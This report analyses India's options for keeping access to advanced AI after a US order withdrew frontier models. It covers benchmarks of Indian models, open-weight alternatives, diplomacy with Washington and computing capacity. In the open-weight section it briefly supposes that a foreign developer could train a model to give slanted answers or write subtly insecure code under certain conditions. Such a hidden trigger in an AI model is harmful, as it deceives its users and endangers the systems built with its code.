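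The most worrying result for a public service is probably on factual reliability. Artificial Analysis found that both Sarvam models tended to answer questions they should have declined, and that they hallucinated (stated false things as fact) at high rates relative to their accuracy. A confident wrong answer about a pension rule, for example, may leave a citizen worse off than no answer.

These scores are eight months old. Artificial Analysis has since moved to a harder version of its index, with nine tests that include long professional and scientific tasks. Artificial Analysis' *Sarvam* lists no score for Sarvam 105B on the new version, so the model cannot be compared directly with Claude Fable 5.2. The gap has most likely widened, because Anthropic has released three versions of Fable since April and Sarvam 105B is still the largest Indian model available.

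EKA-1 is newer, and Soket reports that it scored 95.1% on HumanEval, a test of short programming problems, beating seven open-weight models of similar size. But Soket's scores for two of its competitors are much lower than Sarvam's scores for the same models. Soket reports 41.5% for the Chinese model GLM-4.7-Flash and 74.4% for Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Nano, while Sarvam reports 96.3% and 97.6%. The two companies must have set up the test differently, and EKA-1 would not come first on Sarvam's numbers. EKA-1 may improve, because Soket has yet to give it the final stage of training by trial and reward that most of its competitors have had.

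Much of the gap comes from differences in computing power. A common rule of thumb estimates the number of calculations in training as six times a model's active parameters times its training tokens. For Sarvam 105B, this gives about 7 × 10²³. Outside estimates for GPT-4, which OpenAI finished training in 2022, are around 2 × 10²⁵, nearly 30 times as much. Better methods can make up for some of the difference, but frontier developers also have them.

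### Results in Indian languages

Sarvam reports that its models outperformed other models in Indian languages. It translated 110 English prompts into the 22 scheduled languages, in both native and Latin script, and had Google's Gemini 3 compare its models' answers with those of other models. Sarvam 105B won 90% of the comparisons on average, and Sarvam 30B won 89%.

This is decent evidence that Sarvam's models write Indian languages well. It is weaker evidence that they know more, because the evaluation counted fluency, correct script and length as well as usefulness. The prompts were also originally in English, so they would not test much knowledge of India.

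Soket used tests that come closer to measuring knowledge. MILU is a set of exam questions in English and ten Indian languages, on subjects from agriculture to architecture. In XQuAD-IN, a model reads a passage and answers questions about it.

| Model | MILU (%) | XQuAD-IN (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Muse-Glimmer | 72.6 | 90.2 |
| Gemma-4-26B (Google) | 69.6 | 89.7 |
| Qwen3.8-27B (Alibaba) | 57.4 | 80.2 |
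| **EKA-1 (Soket)** | 49.9 | 86.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B (OpenAI) | 49.3 | 86.8 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash (Z.ai) | 48.5 | 84.6 |
| **Sarvam 30B** | 48.3 | 62.6 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano (Nvidia) | 45.0 | 64.2 |

The two Indian models came fourth and seventh on MILU, about 20 points behind Google's model. The HumanEval discrepancies are a reason for caution, and Soket had no incentive to make Sarvam look good, but it also had no incentive to rank its own model below three foreign ones. The comparison included only a smaller Sarvam model, and Sarvam 105B might have done better.

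A model built for Indian languages may still work less well in them than in English. *MILU* (2024), the paper that introduced the exam questions, includes results for an early Sarvam model with 2 billion parameters. Given five worked examples, the model answered 59.6% of the arts and culture questions correctly in English but only 33.7% in Hindi. Far more text exists in English, and a small model is less able to make up for the difference.

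The Indian models have a clearer advantage in cost. Software designed around English often breaks a Hindi or Tamil word into many tokens, and each token takes computing time. Soket reports that EKA-1 needs 69% fewer tokens than the Chinese model Qwen3 for text in the ten most widely spoken Indian languages. All else equal, answering the same question in Tamil would then take less than a third of the computing. For a helpline that takes millions of simple calls, this saving could matter more than a slightly higher exam score.

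Foreign developers are catching up on language data as well. For its open Nemotron 3.5 models, Nvidia generated about 2.8 trillion tokens of text in 22 Indian languages, mostly by translating English documents with a Google model (*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026)). Translated English documents will not teach a model much about village land records, so Indian developers with access to local material keep some advantage. But Sahdev's argument that India should rely on its languages looks weaker if an American chip company can produce this much Indian-language text.

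### Indian models in defence and other critical departments

According to Business Standard's November report, the government is likely to push for Indian models in critical sectors that it owns or runs, such as defence and aerospace. It might ask critical central and state departments to avoid foreign companies' frontier models completely. Officials have also asked sectors such as defence, which is developing air-gapped systems (ones with no connection to outside networks), to review how they could use models from the IndiaAI Mission.

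The report relies on unnamed officials, who described what the government "could" do. As of early December, the government has announced no such rule. One official said the aim was to have "enough technological capability" to use Indian models in crucial sectors, and that talks with developers about expanding what the models can do were continuing. The official seems to think the models are not ready for all of this work.

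A ban would change little for secret military work. A hosted model such as Claude can't be used on an air-gapped network, and no defence ministry should want to send its plans to servers that a foreign company controls. Confidentiality would be a good reason to prefer a model on Indian machines even if the US had never restricted Anthropic.

Other departments would lose more. An aerospace engineer who uses an AI agent to write and test software would have to switch from a frontier model to an Indian one that, judging by Sarvam's results in April, fails at almost all difficult tasks of this kind. Cybersecurity teams would have the most to lose. Any that use Anthropic's Mythos Preview would have to give it up, and no Indian model has shown a comparable ability to find software flaws. A rule meant to make India safer could easily make it less safe if attackers use frontier models and defenders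 are not allowed to.

A complete ban would also make permanent the kind of loss that Washington imposed for 19 days in June. It would make more sense to require critical departments to keep a tested Indian or open-weight substitute ready, and to let them use better models for work that is not secret. A ban is easier to justify as industrial policy, since government customers would give companies like Soket revenue and practical experience. In that case, the cost to the departments should count as part of the subsidy.

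### Is deployment at scale India's advantage?

Karandikar cited India's digital public infrastructure as evidence for this claim. Its best-known parts are Aadhaar, which gives well over a billion people a number they can use to prove their identity, and UPI, a payments system that handles more than 20 billion transactions a month. A public body runs the shared core of each system and sets the rules for connecting to it, and banks, companies and government departments build their own services on top. A new service can therefore check who somebody is and pay them without building its own identity or payments system.

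With digital infrastructure such as Aadhaar and UPI, an AI assistant for farmers could confirm a caller's identity, check whether a subsidy had arrived and explain any delay. India could probably offer such an assistant to hundreds of millions of people faster than most countries could. But the infrastructure does not make the assistant's answers correct, and the wide use of Aadhaar and UPI does not show that AI is used as widely.

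The government told Parliament in August that 11 hackathons and innovation challenges under the mission had led to 62 prototypes and 20 AI solutions deployed in public institutions. It did not name the 20 solutions or say how many people use them. Tech Observer reports that ten start-ups from these events will scale up their products. Nadkarni reports in *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region* that ministries submitted about 762 suggestions for using AI after the February summit.

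The best example of AI used at scale is in agriculture, and it came from outside these competitions. In 2025 the agriculture ministry sent AI forecasts of the monsoon's arrival to about 38 million farmers by text message. In its telephone surveys in two states, between 31% and 52% of farmers said they had changed their planting decisions as a result. The surveys did not establish whether those farmers grew more.

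There is much less evidence of results in health and education. The National Cancer Grid, a network of cancer hospitals, has taken part in the mission's challenges, and Sarvam has demonstrated its models as tutors. Neither is a measured improvement in patients' health or pupils' learning.

The monsoon forecasts relied on two foreign models, one from Google and one from Europe's weather forecasting centre, combined with Indian rainfall records. Both models are openly available, so India could have kept using them even under an order like the one in June.

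Sarvam 30B runs Sarvam's platform for conversational agents and Sarvam 105B runs its assistant, Indus, so a department that buys either product gets an Indian model. Nobody has published a count of how many public services depend on foreign hosted models, and a department whose contractor chose the model may not know whether it depends on one. The government could find out by asking every supplier which model its product uses and what would happen if that model suddenly became unavailable.

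## Other ways to keep access to advanced AI

On 25 June S. Krishnan, the secretary of MeitY, was in Washington pursuing an alternative to building India's own AI capability. Commentators suggested others that month, including using India's market as leverage and spreading its dependence over more suppliers. Some companies were already moving to open-weight models. Tejasvi Surya, the member of parliament who called for sovereign AI on 13 June, had said India had no alternative to building its own capability. Prokerala reported his complaint that the US had acted "overnight, without notice".

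### Assurances from Washington

Krishnan was leading India's delegation to the second summit of Pax Silica, a US-led group of countries that the State Department launched in December 2025 to build AI supply chains without China. India had joined on the last day of the Delhi summit in February (Bhandari, 2026, *India Signs the Pax Silica*), so it was already a partner when the June order cut it off along with everyone else.

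On 25 June Krishnan told reporters that India "can't have abrupt cutoffs" in a technology it intended to use. *India Seeks US Assurance on AI Tech Access Reliability* (2026) reports that he said the US had explained its view and how it would ensure that "for trusted partners, access will not be an issue". He was more specific with Seth (2026), in *US assures India over AI ‘kill switch’ as ‘Pax Silica’ expands*. He said US officials had "certainly mentioned" that access to technology would not be cut off once provided, and added, "I think that was an assurance."

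The American statements were vaguer. Jacob Helberg, the State Department official who launched Pax Silica, said at the summit that governments "should not approach AI primarily through the lens of restriction". Fable 5 was still offline that day. He also defended a "very careful, deliberate approach" to releasing the most advanced models, according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026). When the news agency ANI asked him about the talks with India, he called them too sensitive to discuss publicly and promised "a gradual measured approach to how we release Anthropic's models" (*US-India AI Technology Approvals and Security Talks*, 2026). He was talking about who gets a model and when, and did not promise that a model would never be withdrawn.

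Even if US officials meant exactly what Krishnan reported, their promise covers only technology the US has already provided. Krishnan told Seth that the officials were looking at an internal review of models before release. They could use that review to withhold the most powerful models from India without breaking the promise. India would then face fewer sudden losses of access but might get less technology. Access to Mythos is already limited in a similar way, since Indian organisations have to apply for it.

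By early December neither government had published a binding commitment on access to models. In November India signed the San Francisco Declaration, in which Pax Silica partners agree to treat protecting AI supply chains as a "shared endeavour" (Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026)). Open Magazine's *India Joins US-Led Declaration to Secure AI Supply Chains Amid China Competition* lists the declaration's subjects as semiconductors, critical minerals, energy, advanced manufacturing and AI infrastructure, but not access to models.

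Pax Silica may not offer much more than this. In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, Bean considers it the best way for the US to pursue its aims. But he acknowledges the criticism that it is non-binding and centred on the US, and he finds few tangible results so far. Membership hasn't protected Singapore, which was among the countries facing the new US curbs that Hindustan Times reported in November.

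The way the Commerce Department issues these orders could also undermine a promise to India. An "is informed" letter takes effect immediately, and according to Kessler, no other department reviewed the one in June. If he is right, Commerce could issue another without knowing what the State Department, which hosted the event where officials reassured Krishnan, has promised India.

A written privilege would be better than a remark at a summit, but the one India already had made no difference. In 2018 the Commerce Department moved India into a group of close partners that can receive many controlled goods without individual licences, but Lutnick's letter required a licence for every destination. A later administration could also change course. Bhandari points out that the US Government Accountability Office does not consider the withdrawal of Biden's AI Diffusion Framework formally complete,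 because the administration still has to submit the withdrawal to Congress.

India might have more success with a narrower request, such as asking for its power grid operators, large hospitals and payment systems to be exempted in advance from any future control. On 26 June Lutnick restored access to Mythos 5 for a list of named American organisations, so the department can evidently exempt particular users while a control stays in force. A guaranteed notice period would help more companies, but an official who believes a model is already dangerous is unlikely to wait 90 days.

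The Indian government has not relied on the assurance alone. On 30 June, government sources told ANI that the US wanted some restrictions on AI before it spread widely, and that India was supporting its own models to achieve strategic autonomy.

### India's market as leverage

Rohit Yadav, who teaches at a business school in Mumbai, thinks India should use the bargaining power it already has. In *The fable lesson*, Yadav (2026) describes India as the largest market for AI users and developers after the US and China. He cites a report that 41% of Indian workers use AI almost every day, compared with 26% in China and 19% in the US. He argues that no AI company can ignore such a market, and that this mutual need gives India more power than "any dream of total self-reliance".

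He is probably right about companies. According to Lakshmi T, Anthropic has opened an office in Bengaluru and made three senior Indian appointments in seven months. Indian banks could use that interest to negotiate better contracts, such as ones that include help moving to another model if one goes offline. But India has less bargaining power than its second place behind the US suggests, because it accounted for only 5.8% of Anthropic's customer base in 2025.

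The US government, not a company, made the decision in June. Anthropic objected to the order but obeyed it. Kapoor and Zutshi, of the Institute for Competitiveness in India, make this point against relying on the market, writing that "being a customer is not the same as having control". The scale of the order strengthens their case. Washington closed the two models to the whole world outside the US, a far bigger market than India. If losing all of those customers did not deter the government, losing only the Indian ones would hardly have done so.

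Bhandari calls the episode a "wake-up call" for people who expected India's size to earn it preferential access. He notes that when Anthropic first released Mythos Preview, in April, it gave the model to roughly 40 organisations, all of them American except the British government's AI safety institute. Britain has far fewer AI users than India, but it had a public body that could test the model. Bhandari thinks India might have earned early access if it had built safety institutes, testing frameworks and secure company systems. India was not shut out for long, since it joined Anthropic's Project Glasswing in June, along with 14 other countries.

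India can use access to its market to influence the US government when there is time to negotiate. Lakshmi T reports that the two countries signed a trade deal earlier in 2026 in which the US cut its tariff on Indian goods from 25% to 18% and India cut duties on American industrial products. The deal also eased India's access to AI chips. This is decent evidence that the US will trade technology for market access, and India could ask for models to be included next time. Market access did not help in June because the security order took effect on a Friday evening, and the models were gone before India could negotiate.

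Besides relying on the market, Yadav wants India to spread its AI partnerships over several companies and countries, keep subsidising compute and local models, and press for fair access at international forums. He quotes Saket Dandotia, the founder of the Indian start-up Onetab.ai, which the restriction affected, as saying that diversification buys time but not independence. An advocate of full domestic capability could quote that line against Yadav, but he argues that a competitive frontier model needs more computing power than India can get and a chip industry it does not have. Time is also valuable, since a company that could manage without Fable 5 for 19 days would have come through June without much trouble.

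### Open-weight models

An open-weight model is the most direct way to gain that time, but only if a company downloads the model and tests its software with it before anything goes wrong.

This need not be very expensive. DeepSeek-V3, which a Chinese company published in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters. Stored at one byte each, they take up 671 gigabytes. A server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes of GPU memory, so a bank would need two. At the public pool's price of ₹140 an hour, renting all 16 GPUs for a year would cost just under ₹2 crore, or about $200,000. A smaller model might fit on a single GPU. The bank would pay more if it had many users, but it would not have to train anything.

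Lakshmi T reports that in June the AI start-up Lindy moved all of its Claude traffic to DeepSeek, and that Chinese open models took the top four places on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many competing models. Switching is evidently practical for at least some commercial work. But Lindy did not have to leave Claude, since Anthropic's older models were still running, and the much lower price of Chinese models was probably part of the attraction. OpenRouter's customers have also chosen a service that makes switching easy. A hospital that has spent months approving one model for its records would find switching much harder.

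The figures also do not show that these customers ran the models themselves. Holding a copy of a model protects a company from losing access to it. A company that switches from servers in the US to servers in China still depends on a hosted model, which the Chinese government could shut off just as abruptly.

A downloaded model also stays the same until its user replaces it, which matters to a pensions office that has checked the model's answers. The government's Economic Survey, in a chapter that India Budget published in January, says users of proprietary models can never know what changes the supplier is making. The chapter also says open models lower entry costs and reduce dependence on a single supplier, but warns of uneven quality and fragmentation if nobody coordinates their use.

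The best open models are often Chinese, which gives Surya his strongest objection. He said that India has "its own unique security challenges", and China, with which it has a disputed border, is surely one of them. India banned TikTok and dozens of other Chinese apps in 2020. A model running on a machine with no outside connection is safer than an app in one respect, because it cannot send data to Beijing. But its developer could have trained it to give slanted answers or write subtly insecure code in certain circumstances, and there is no reliable way to find such behaviour by inspecting the weights. That risk seems reasonable when using a Chinese model to summarise invoices, but not when using one to write software for the armed forces.

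Chinese developers may also stop publishing their weights, whether for commercial reasons or because their government tells them to.

The diplomatic risk is harder to manage because it affects India's other options. Krishnan's assurance was for "trusted partners" in a group that exists to keep China out of AI supply chains. If Indian ministries moved to DeepSeek in case they lost access to Claude, Washington might trust India less, making that loss more likely. Private companies running Chinese models would presumably cause less alarm, though the warning Gupta reported about geopolitical signals also covered companies.

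India can avoid part of this problem by keeping copies of open-weight models from other countries. Google's Gemma, for example, did much better than the Indian models on Soket's test of Indian exam questions. The US government could still try to stop American companies from publishing new open-weight models.

Others still argue for full domestic capability. The Pioneer's *Bricks without blueprints*, published before the June order, calls for a heavily funded national mission to train models on Indian languages and legal frameworks, with the weights stored in India in case foreign companies' services are restricted. Storing a copy of Gemma in India would protect against that equally well. The better argument for training models domestically is that engineers who have trained a model know how to repair it and build the next one, while downloading somebody else's teaches them much less. India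 Budget's chapter concedes in a footnote that India's current frontier efforts will produce "valuable process knowledge" that other projects can use.

### Managed interdependence

Joshi's alternative to self-reliance is "managed interdependence", in which a country builds what it can and forms partnerships that stop any one supplier from dictating terms. *Is AI sovereignty possible* (Wyckoff, Kyosovska and colleagues, 2026) presents the same idea and warns that national AI programmes can end in protectionism and duplicated or stranded public investment. Joshi develops the idea by comparing India with the United Arab Emirates (UAE).

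| | India | UAE |
|---|---|---|
| Main advantage | Over 1.4 billion people and a large pool of talent | Sovereign wealth and centralised government |
| Money | $5.5 billion raised by 1,700 firms since 2024 | A reported $148 billion invested at home and abroad since the start of 2024 |
| Models | Sarvam and BharatGen, for Indian languages | Falcon, Jais and K2 Think, which promote Arabic culture |
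| Main dependence | American GPUs and cloud services | American chips and frontier models |
| Source of leverage | Market, talent and its own data rules | Hosting American supercomputers and investing in American firms |

The UAE first tried to work with both China and the US. In 2023 the Biden administration restricted exports to the UAE because of its ties to Chinese technology firms, and the country moved closer to the US. In Joshi's account, this gave the UAE bargaining power but not independence, since it relies on the US more than before and has had to align its security standards with American ones. She describes its investments in the US as "a form of geopolitical insurance".

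That insurance did not work in June, when the UAE received no exemption despite $148 billion of investment. Joshi's essay appeared five days after the order but does not discuss it. Her argument may work better for chips, because the US government has tended to negotiate over those country by country.

Her main example is a supercomputer planned for India. G42, the UAE's leading AI company, agreed in February to set it up with the American chip company Cerebras. The UAE is to provide the money and Cerebras the chips, and the machine will operate under Indian rules, including a requirement to keep data in the country. Its planned capacity is 8 exaflops. If that figure is for 16-bit precision, the machine would match roughly 8,000 H100s, about a fifth of the IndiaAI Mission's pool.

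India would gain a large machine without paying for it, and the machine would keep running if the US government later stopped chip sales. But G42 reportedly owns and operates the facilities it builds for governments, so India would rely on an Emirati company for the facility and an American one for the chips. A hospital that lost access to a US model could use the machine only if G42 gave it computing capacity.

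The same problem affects India's wider efforts to diversify. The Innovator's *Focus On AI* reports that India uses Nvidia's chips and is exploring Google's, AMD's, Cerebras's and SambaNova's, as well as DeepSeek's models. All five chip suppliers are American, so the Commerce Department could restrict them all at once. The government's national cloud may give India more control, because it is increasingly shifting from foreign providers to Indian ones such as Tata, Reliance and Airtel.

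American suppliers have reasons to make this difficult. ORF America's *How the United States and India Can Overcome the Sovereign Compute Trap* describes a direct tension between India's pursuit of its own infrastructure and US efforts to export chips, cloud services and cables as an integrated package. A customer who buys the whole package will struggle to replace one part later.

### The Economic Survey's case against chasing scale

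Five months before Karandikar spoke, the government's economists advised against trying to match frontier AI. The Economic Survey chapter from India Budget argues that closing the gap would involve "prohibitive fiscal costs" and that export restrictions on the best chips make it harder. Data centres would also compete with households and industry for power, finance and water. The chapter recommends small models built for particular tasks, many of which could run on phones and personal computers. It concludes that complete technological self-sufficiency is "neither feasible nor efficient".

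The economists supported this with a simulation of Indian data centre operators over ten years. To expand, each operator needed finance, GPUs and a connection to the electricity grid. In the baseline case, demand for data centre capacity grew by 24% a year and India accounted for 4% of world demand for GPUs. Operators struggled to find finance at first, but a shortage of GPUs was the main obstacle for most of the period. With faster Indian growth and easier credit, more operators raised money early and then had to wait for GPUs. When foreign demand grew at nearly twice the baseline pace, GPU prices rose, finance stayed scarce for longer, and operators who raised money still had to wait for GPUs.

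The chapter describes this as a stress test, and the result depends partly on its assumptions. Operators in the simulation obtain GPUs partly by chance and after a minimum delay, and the economists did not test a case in which India makes its own. Someone who shares Karandikar's view could take the same result as a reason to build an Indian GPU. The economists partly support that view, since they expect the semiconductor programme to meet a growing share of India's demand. They also warn that relying on foreign multinationals for AI could limit the country's diplomatic choices.

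Small models on phones would keep simple services running through any embargo. But customers wanted Fable 5 in June for difficult work such as programming, where a small model is a poor replacement.

Surya would presumably reply that a country of India's "civilisational weight" should not settle for small models. That explains why India might want a frontier model, but he gave no estimate of its cost or how long it would take to build. Kapoor and Zutshi have a more developed answer. They point to Singapore, which built research institutions for biomedical science before it had much of an industry, recruited scientists from abroad and saw the results compound over the years. They argue that India should do the same for frontier AI and that it needs "conditions for ten Sarvams", meaning many competing laboratories.

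They only partly advocate full domestic capability. They dismiss "checklists for AI sovereignty" such as buying GPUs, building data centres and funding a few start-ups, which describes much of what the government has done. They want an "AI continuity doctrine" to preserve India's freedom to act as access to frontier AI tightens, but do not say what it would contain. They also accept that India cannot yet stop relying on foreign frontier models.

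### Building something the world needs

Bhandari's case for making what other countries need is based on ASML, the Dutch company whose machines print the most advanced chips. In the 1990s ASML was a distant third behind the Japanese companies Nikon and Canon. It designed lenses with the German company Zeiss, formed a European research consortium in 1998 to work on extreme ultraviolet light, and later worked with Intel, which did not want to depend on a single supplier. It is now the only company that makes extreme ultraviolet machines.

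For India he suggests advanced packaging, particularly interposers, the layers that connect the chips in a package. These need only a 65-nanometre process, which is within the range of Tata's fab at Dholera. He also argues that most US export controls apply to other parts of the industry, so India could work on packaging with less interference. NITI Aayog has recommended that India aim to be among the world's top three in this field.

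This is the most practical link anyone has made between the chips India will soon be able to make and the AI chips it needs. But it would take a long time to produce any leverage. ASML's customers began making chips in volume with extreme ultraviolet light only about 20 years after the consortium started.

The June order also raises doubts about how much protection such leverage gives. The Netherlands has ASML, Taiwan has TSMC and South Korea has SK hynix and Samsung, yet all three countries lost access to Fable 5 on the same evening as India. The Dutch government, under American pressure, has also stopped ASML from selling its best machines to China. Being indispensable would probably help deter a cut-off aimed at India in particular, but it is much less useful against an official who restricts a model worldwide because he thinks it is unsafe.

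### Where the camps agree

The disagreement is narrower than Surya's phrase "no alternative" suggests. He did not explain what sovereign AI capability would include, and none of the others wants India to depend on a single foreign model. Yadav, the most sceptical about building a frontier model, wants more Indian models for farming, welfare and schools. Krishnan asked Washington for reliable access in June and announced the plan for an Indian GPU in November.

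There is also broad agreement that India cannot make every part of AI itself. Krishnan said in Washington that both governments recognised that no single country could build the whole AI ecosystem. Carnegie Endowment (2026) similarly argues that aiming to produce every layer at home conflicts with how the AI value chain works.

The dispute is over how much to spend on getting closer to the frontier. Yadav and the Economic Survey would put scarce money into uses where India has an advantage, while Kapoor and Zutshi think a country without frontier laboratories will always have to buy AI from others. Both approaches need the same GPUs. The 4,096 GPUs that Sarvam received for six months could instead have run 256 copies of DeepSeek-V3 for the same period, at 16 GPUs each. The copies would have been much more useful during another shutdown like June's, but nobody in India would have learned how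 to train a large model by running them.
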